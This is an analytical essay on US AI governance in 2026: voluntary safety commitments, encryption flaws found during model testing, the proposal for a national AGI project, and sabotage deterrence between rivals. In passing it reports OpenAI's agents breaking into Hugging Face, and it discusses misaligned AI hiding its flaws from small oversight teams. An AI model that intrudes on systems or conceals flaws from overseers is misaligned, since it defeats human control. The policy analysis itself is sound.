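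Nobody outside the companies enforces any of this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism, and Görgen notes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that the committee in question is each company's own board. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

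If OpenAI had signed the commitment a year earlier, an auditor's report on the Medicare breach would have gone to OpenAI's board, but the published terms would not have required the company to tell Australia any sooner. A team with real authority over testing might have helped more, since employees had complained about the lack of one. But OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee, and it did not prevent the company's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

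The signatories and the government disagree about what comes next. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the commitment a start, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", but Trump still opposes federal legislation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, which would define, among other things, how companies report incidents, including their own.

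### The weaknesses in encryption

The last episode looks better for the companies. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They told the US government about the weaknesses, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and are withholding their methods. Both are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

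Anthropic had published earlier results in July, when the risk was lower. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and anyone able to exploit the findings might be able to read other people's secrets or impersonate them. As far as outsiders know, the companies neither used this advantage nor tried to sell it.

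The companies chose who would learn of the weaknesses first. It is normal in computer security to tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which on 2 December urged a faster move to the new standards, spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. Other countries depend on the same cryptography, and the companies name no other government that they told. According to The Record, the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but the public cannot check this because they are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

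The public announcements went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the NSA called for urgent upgrades, other official statements played down the danger, and Bitcoin's price plunged. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the same day that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". So the government can already hold the companies to the September commitment in public, even though it cannot enforce it.

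The companies also had practical reasons to speak up. Their own systems were exposed, and because two of them had made such discoveries independently, each had to expect that others, including foreign governments, would soon do the same. A company with a decisive lead would face much less pressure to speak up. It could fix its own systems, keep the discovery to itself, and expect no rival to find it for a long time.

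## A US government project: Aschenbrenner's proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that companies would not be making decisions like these for much longer. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build AGI. He called this a forecast more than a recommendation, but he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

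### The argument

His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will decide military power. Aschenbrenner expects the whole US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could settle a war.
2. A company cannot keep its model weights from a determined state. Protecting them would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities and physical defence of the data centres, much of which only a government can provide.
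3. A secure lead buys time for safety. A project that is well ahead can delay its next training run when its alignment tests look ambiguous. Competing companies can do this only if they all agree, and regulators would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week.
4. Only a government has a legitimate chain of command for such a weapon. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, whereas the special governance of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".
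5. The US government should therefore take charge of superintelligence, and it will do so once officials accept the first premise.

Aschenbrenner thinks the second premise almost justifies a government project by itself, but a company could accept the state's help with security and still decide what to build. He would probably reply that a company under that much supervision is private in name only. He may be right, but then the important question is who gives the orders, and the need for security doesn't settle that.

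The third premise depends on how large the lead is. On the simple growth model used earlier, a project six months ahead has a 32-fold advantage during an intelligence explosion. If it pauses for three months and its rival does not, the advantage falls to less than sixfold. Aschenbrenner imagines officials weighing a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He does not say what they should do, and he is not confident a government would handle it competently. A merger would stop American companies from racing each other, but it would not end the race with China, which his argument is mostly about.

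For the fourth premise, he relies on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which Americans do not control by giving each company its own arsenal. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests because the US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The president is elected, which is a real advantage over a chief executive, but copying the nuclear chain of command would not answer the objection that one person should not hold so much power.

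Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this problem. In a footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. This leaves open whether such checks could prevent a coup.

### What the project would look like

Aschenbrenner's model for the project is the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect outright nationalisation, but he does not rule it out. The government, the big cloud providers and the AI companies might form a joint venture, and the companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

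Aschenbrenner considers this an unusually large private-sector role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies can make parts of a nuclear weapon but are never allowed to possess a finished one. After the most dangerous period, companies could sell civilian applications, as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner.

The US would bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The US would still lead the coalition, so the other members would have less say than in a project they all owned jointly.

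### The forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions, and several have now come due.

| Forecast | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks | 2025–26 | Happened |
| Spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget | By 2027 | Happened |
| AI gives a frightening demonstration, for example by hacking critical systems on its own | Before the project starts | Arguably happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
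| Officials seriously ask whether the US needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly happened, and a commission proposed one early, in 2024 |
| The companies merge and the project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028–29 | Open |
| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | Open |

The first two verdicts come from Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). Witt also credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that traditional software firms would struggle. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on these ideas. According to Varun, it lost around $35 billion in July 2026 but is still up 88.5% for the year.

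Aschenbrenner has been right so far about the technology and the money, but not yet about the government. After the attack on Hugging Face, the White House settled for a voluntary commitment with no enforcement. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public, which seems inconsistent with an imminent merger under the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government about the weaknesses in encryption but kept control of their models. National security officials are more involved than they were in 2024, as he expected, but their involvement has not required a government project.

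The forecast has two years left to run. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to March 2020, when the US went within weeks from ignoring Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions. If he is right that the government moves late and all at once, little government action in 2026 is only weak evidence against him, and nobody can test this part of his forecast much before the deadline.

Other forecasters were more sceptical. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. According to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), an opinion piece by the economist Sebastien Laye, the participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is in a few private companies, but thought it could help protect those companies from spies.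 Laye would go further and copy the programme that sped up Covid vaccines, with the government setting targets, coordinating computing power and providing security while companies did the research.

Opinion on a government project does not divide along the usual national security lines. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), because he thinks oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs and freedom. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute opposes it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his view, every technological revolution brings such proposals.

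### A commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

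The commission described AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to provide the money. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others.

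The commission's recommendation would carry out only half of Aschenbrenner's proposal. The commission wanted speed and money, but it did not recommend merging the companies, setting up a chain of command or taking any safety measure. Without those, a programme would mostly help several companies race faster. One journalist called the evidence for the recommendation threadbare. Congress has not acted on it, even though Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

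### The Genesis Mission

The government has come closest to such a project, at least in its language, with the Genesis Mission. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and to use it to train models for particular sciences and automate research. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. Unlike Aschenbrenner's project, the order does not aim to build AGI, and it gives the government no control over frontier companies.

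In its first year, the mission selected 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the latest awards, which give $159 million to 12 of them. One project will build a simulation of an experimental fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will design microchips that can withstand radiation and extreme cold. The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but it is a research tool, not superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

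Companies take part in the Genesis Mission as partners and suppliers. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The government therefore relies on the frontier companies for some of its most advanced AI, whereas under Aschenbrenner's plan they would work for the government.

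The Genesis Mission's funding is also far too small for an AGI project. The order set no budget, as Scientific American noted at the time. By July 2026, Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, put the total at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. That is about 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of the economy. Anthropic alone has to pay about 14 times the mission's total within a year to meet its own commitments. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to fund it. Genesis is a science programme, but it does give the government a secure platform, vetting procedures and contracts with the frontier companies, all of which a later AGI project could use.

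### How large a training run could a national project reach?

A national project could have far more computing power than any company had in July 2025, when Epoch AI studied the question. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assume that the government pools private companies' chips and spends on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At their peaks, these took 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho conclude that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 500 times as many as in the largest run known by July 2025.

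They reach this range in two ways. The first starts from money. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, and 30% more in each later year. The chips then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

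The second way starts from the number of chips the US would have. If Nvidia's sales continued on trend, that would be the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 processors, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible, because energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could give the project's orders priority.

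They list several reasons why this might be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before one this large. The government has not begun to spend on this scale, so the calculation based on money no longer holds for 2027, though the one based on chips might, because it relies on hardware that companies would buy anyway.

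Berg and Ho's estimate of what pooling would achieve without new money is more useful for assessing a decisive lead. They find that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring growth in computing power forward by about a year. That is longer than the three to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones. However, a year's growth in computing power may not translate into a year's growth in capability, and the merged project would lose whatever speed comes from competition among American companies.

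### Seven safety features

Aschenbrenner complained that scarcely anyone had worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse took up part of that work in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She considers a case in which the US government has already brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, as well as on precedents in government and the companies' own safety policies. She recommends seven features:

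1. Information escalation: technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff can also raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and someone has to resolve them.
2. Pause protocols: the project halts development when risks cross thresholds it has set in advance. Technical staff as well as leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage requires a positive case that it is safe.
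3. Board oversight: technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what existing ones may do.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division: specialists track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or a power grab inside the project.
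6. A verification project: engineers develop ways to check whether countries are complying with a treaty to limit AI, for example through controls built into chips.
7. An automated research plan: the board limits how much authority AI systems have when they do research, and the project directs them towards safety as well as capabilities.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling emergency reports on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The duty to resolve staff concerns matters because fast reporting only helps if the recipients act, and OpenAI's managers reportedly did not in 2026.

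The board is the most important of the seven because it could say no to the project's leaders. It is also the hardest to establish, since Congress would have to create it and give it powers that a president in a hurry would resent. In the kind of year Aschenbrenner describes, officials would tell the board every week that a delay might hand the lead to China. The plans for responding to an internal power grab have a similar weakness, because they are of little use if the people responsible for carrying them out are the ones taking power. Hastings-Woodhouse's remaining safeguard is to keep the option of abandoning the race if the project finds it cannot build AGI safely. A programme "dedicated to racing", as the commission put it, seems very unlikely to choose that option.

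### Is AGI more like a bomb or like electricity?

One early critic accepted that AGI was coming and would be essential to military power, but denied that a Manhattan Project would follow. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing are also essential to every army, and the government did not take over those industries. It buys their products and keeps secret only the last few steps of making a weapon, since someone who knows how to generate electricity cannot build a stealth bomber from that knowledge alone. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception, and AGI will be an input to thousands of products, most of them harmless.

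The critic found support in Aschenbrenner's own essay, where he argued that models at the time were "hobbled" and needed tools and context to be useful. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% on its own and 14–23% when used inside Devin, a commercial coding agent. If the military's advantage lies in its tools and secret data, it can protect those and leave the models to companies.

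Other readers replied that such tools are cheap to build, whereas training the model is extremely expensive. A rival who stole the weights would skip the training and could add the tools in a few months. In that respect, weights resemble enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to make.

The disagreement is about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon, which depends on the weapon. Cyberattacks may take little, as the attack on Hugging Face and the discoveries about encryption suggest. Drones and missiles still need factories, however capable the model that designs them. So far the critic has better predicted what the government would do, because under Genesis the government treats AI much as the Pentagon treats electricity. But a single theft of weights that led to a serious attack could quickly change the government's approach, and Aschenbrenner expects the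 discovery of Chinese spies in the companies to be one of the triggers for such a change.

### The objection to secrecy

A project in a secure facility would also keep out people who might notice its mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects whoever builds it to hide it for months while using it to build something better. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak.

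Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that these few people believe to be aligned. The most dangerous kind of misalignment leads a system to hide its own flaws, and a small team in a hurry is poorly placed to catch it. Even if the AI were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power and be tempted to abuse it.

Kokotajlo adds that secrecy would mainly keep Americans in the dark, because the Chinese government would probably learn of an American AGI project anyway. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies found out. Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he feared that announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can in any case.

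Kokotajlo would require developers to disclose how capable their best internal models are and to publish their reasons for thinking them safe, but he does not want the project to publish its weights. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in use internally, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and he is less confident in these specific policies than in the general argument.

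In 2026, Transluce caught intrusions by OpenAI's agents that OpenAI had missed, which supports his point about the value of outsiders. A government project could give security clearances to evaluators like Transluce and METR, but it would choose which ones, and they could not warn the public if officials ignored their findings. The objection also applies to a secretive company, but it is more serious for a government, which can classify the evidence and prosecute anyone who leaks it.

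Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could agree on locking up the weights while publishing the safety case. They would find it harder to agree on access for ten thousand researchers, because anyone who can question a model can try to copy it by training another model on its answers. Monitoring would make large-scale copying difficult, but a foreign agent among the researchers could still learn what the model can do. Kokotajlo expects foreign governments to find that out anyway.

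## The objection that rivals would sabotage a national project

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if other countries let the US finish it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that they would not. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They say a state that tried to monopolize superintelligence would threaten its rivals with domination if it succeeded and with disaster if it lost control of its AI. They expect the rivals to sabotage the project before either could happen, so they think no state should try.

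### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers leave each other alone because each could destroy the other in return. MAIM works in four steps:

1. A rival watches. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most companies is also lax enough for foreign spies to learn a good deal about the work inside.
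2. The rival sees a warning sign. The main one is what the authors call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. This could start an intelligence explosion.
3. The rival responds in stages. It moves from spying to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each stage gives the other side a chance to back down.
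4. The project's owner foresees all this. It expects to lose the project before finishing it, so it holds back.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that states threaten to stop a project before it is complete, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The original MAIM paper predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they make the standoff more stable. They could build data centres far from cities, tell each other what would provoke an attack, allow inspections, and leave their projects unfortified.

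The paper's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, who might not respond to threats of sabotage. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and have developers build safeguards into their models. Competitiveness means staying strong without a monopoly, for example by making more AI chips and drones in the US so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

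Deterrence requires weaker security than nonproliferation does. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. But if Chinese intelligence can get past a project's defences, other thieves may be able to as well.

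### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want the US to race. Like Aschenbrenner, these people think superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these beliefs. They argue that anyone who holds them should expect three dangers:

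- War: rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it while they still could.
- Loss of control: an AI that can defeat every army would be catastrophic to lose control of. It could also get that far ahead only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.
- Power concentration: whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as the US had over China.

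The US could run a national project without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the significance of superintelligence, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they were likely to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals who did not understand the significance would not be racing, so the US would have no reason to race. They doubt that anyone could hide a project of this size. Rivals would be confident of winning only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

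Tight security makes sabotage more likely, because rivals that can't keep up by stealing the weights have more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock up the weights would therefore remove China's least violent way of staying level.

Several of the premises are open to doubt. If AI improves gradually and spreads through economies as earlier technologies did, other states can keep up militarily and nobody gains a decisive lead. Nuclear deterrence might also survive superintelligence. Delaney notes that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads would probably survive even an ingenious attack on an arsenal. The Chinese government may not be well informed, since many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. And a state that wants dominance more than security might accept the risk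 of war.

Someone who denies that superintelligence would be decisive also gives up the main reason to race. But someone who denies that rivals are well informed can still favor racing, since the US might race because it expects China to be slower to recognize that superintelligence would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman do not really answer this objection.

They also dispute that states are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even quite unreliable inspections could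 keep both sides from racing.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to a lone racer. If winning alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. People who think the US could win safely would choose a high number, and people who expect war or loss of control would choose a low one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

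### When sabotage is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers shows when a follower would attack. Suppose the follower would lose 100 points if the leader came to dominate it. If the follower launched a missile strike on the leader's data centres, it would lose an expected 30 points to retaliation, whether or not the strike worked. A successful strike would remove the threat of domination.

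If the follower counts domination as a loss of 100 points and thinks there is a 90% chance that the project will lead to it, the follower expects to lose 90 points by waiting. If a strike has an 80% chance of working, the follower expects to lose only 48 points by attacking, 30 from the strike itself and 18 from the remaining risk (20% of 90), so it attacks.

| What the follower can see | Chance of domination, in its view | Chance that a strike works | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Better choice |
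|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous project | 90% | 80% | 90 | 48 | Strike |
| A dangerous project in dispersed data centres | 90% | 30% | 90 | 93 | Wait |
| A harmless project | 5% | 80% | 5 | 31 | Wait |
| Too little to tell | 40% | 80% | 40 | 38 | Strike |
| Too little to tell, with dispersed data centres | 40% | 30% | 40 | 58 | Wait |

The follower should strike when the chance of domination multiplied by the chance of success exceeds 0.3. Visibility can therefore prompt an attack on a dangerous project or prevent one on a harmless project. A follower that cannot tell the two apart must treat them the same way. In the fourth row, it attacks even though it thinks the project will probably not lead to domination.

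The ladder of responses appears when the follower can choose kinds of sabotage with smaller penalties. Suppose it loses only 5 points by launching a cyberattack, but the attack works just 30% of the time. At a 40% chance of domination, the follower's expected loss from a cyberattack is 33 points, which is less than from either waiting or launching a missile strike. Above a 50% chance, the missile strike becomes the better choice.

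The threat of sabotage might still not deter the leader. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 points to the leader and stopping is worth nothing. If it expects a strike that works 80% of the time, it still has a 20% chance of winning, worth 20 points, so the prospect of losing its data centres is not enough to deter it. It would stop only if the fighting after the strike would do it more than 20 points of harm, so the deterrent in this example is mostly the risk of war.

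Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, he estimates a 60% chance that the US backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. On his numbers, MAIM is a serious possibility, but neither government should count on it.

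### Would a rival know when to act?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He finds the worst problems with its red lines, the limits a state must not cross. Companies automate research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. The speed-up that Amodei described in September supports Abecassis's argument, because it would be hard to name the day anyone crossed a line.

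Abecassis also thinks automated research comes too late to serve as a red line, because an intelligence explosion might be over before a rival could respond. He considers the plan for inspections circular, because states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that spies would recognise the danger even if they were watching closely. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had trained relatively cheaply. American analysts might equally raise a false alarm if they saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and took it for a bid for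 dominance. Rivals would also have to watch at least a dozen American developers, and spying on them can itself cause a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. If that proves too short, they suggest, states could agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The US has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a grid failure, but a rival might not notice the automation of research.

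Abecassis would put the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to see, but a limit there would delay the benefits of advanced AI and would probably cover data centres that American companies have already built.

### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project but not stop it. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games he has seen, the US and China regularly sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly, though he admits this is a small sample.

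Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a determined state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move them underground or spread training across many sites. Katzke and Futerman concede that distributed training would make a treaty harder to verify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that computing is still concentrated, that its supply chains are fragile, and that hardening a project against attack would slow it down in the race.

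Deterrence could fail even if rivals could destroy the project. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They argue that the threat would push a state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defence. A state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original paper's and easier to believe.

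### Escalation and the alternatives

Wildeford and Delaney warn that the US could deter sabotage with threats of its own. In 2018 the Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Faced with such a threat, China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

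Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages it is acting in self-defence. They are right that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous even without MAIM. But they also want governments to become more willing to accept attacks on AI projects, which would make a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack.

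Some RAND researchers want to reduce the fear of attack instead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, inspired by measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear standoff. Resilience makes sabotage less likely to work, so a follower has less reason to try it. But if only the leader is resilient, the follower has no good way to stop a lead it fears.

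### Companies and coalitions

A company with the same lead would face much the same danger, because nothing in the example depends on who owns the data centres. According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Private companies were building that AI. A national project would probably alarm China more, because it would remove any doubt that the American military would get the models.

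A company might be safer from sabotage at first, because its data centres also serve ordinary customers and attacking them would look like attacking the civilian economy. But a company cannot negotiate red lines with a foreign government or threaten retaliation. Its own government might also let it race for fear of losing. Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if China begins to sabotage American AI, so a company's project could become a national one in the middle of a crisis.

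A coalition would have fewer potential saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would worry about an American intelligence recursion, since a loss of control would threaten them too, and joint oversight could ease that worry. A coalition could also spread its data centres across several countries, which would make a strike less likely to succeed and turn more countries against the attacker. China and Russia would still be outside the coalition, and they would face a stronger opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A coalition could make the consequences of such an attack worse for the attacker, but to remove the motive it would have to offer the excluded states a share in the project or a believable promise to leave them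 alone.

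## One Western project or several, and the risk of a coup

Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on merging the American AI companies, has dangers besides foreign sabotage. A merger would end the companies' ability to check one another and bring whatever they built much closer to the president. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, weighs these dangers against the benefits. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note, and they updated it in March 2025.

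They count AGI development as centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, because the government has either merged the companies or shut down all but the leader. Several companies that each needed a permit for every large training run would not count. They use "Western" mostly to mean American, since they expect no serious contender outside the US and China.

### Racing between Western companies

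A single project would have no Western rival, so centralisation would reduce racing within the West. Davidson and Hadshar are fairly sure of this, but not of how large the reduction would be. Teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could instead restrain several companies by regulating them. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

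The post called it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing. That looks less feasible after OpenAI's accidents and the unenforced White House commitment of 2026. Customers have not applied much pressure either. In 2025 a commenter on the post pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many users, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson accepted this as evidence against his view, though he doubted that a typical government project would do much better. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing, and by then he thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

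### Racing with China

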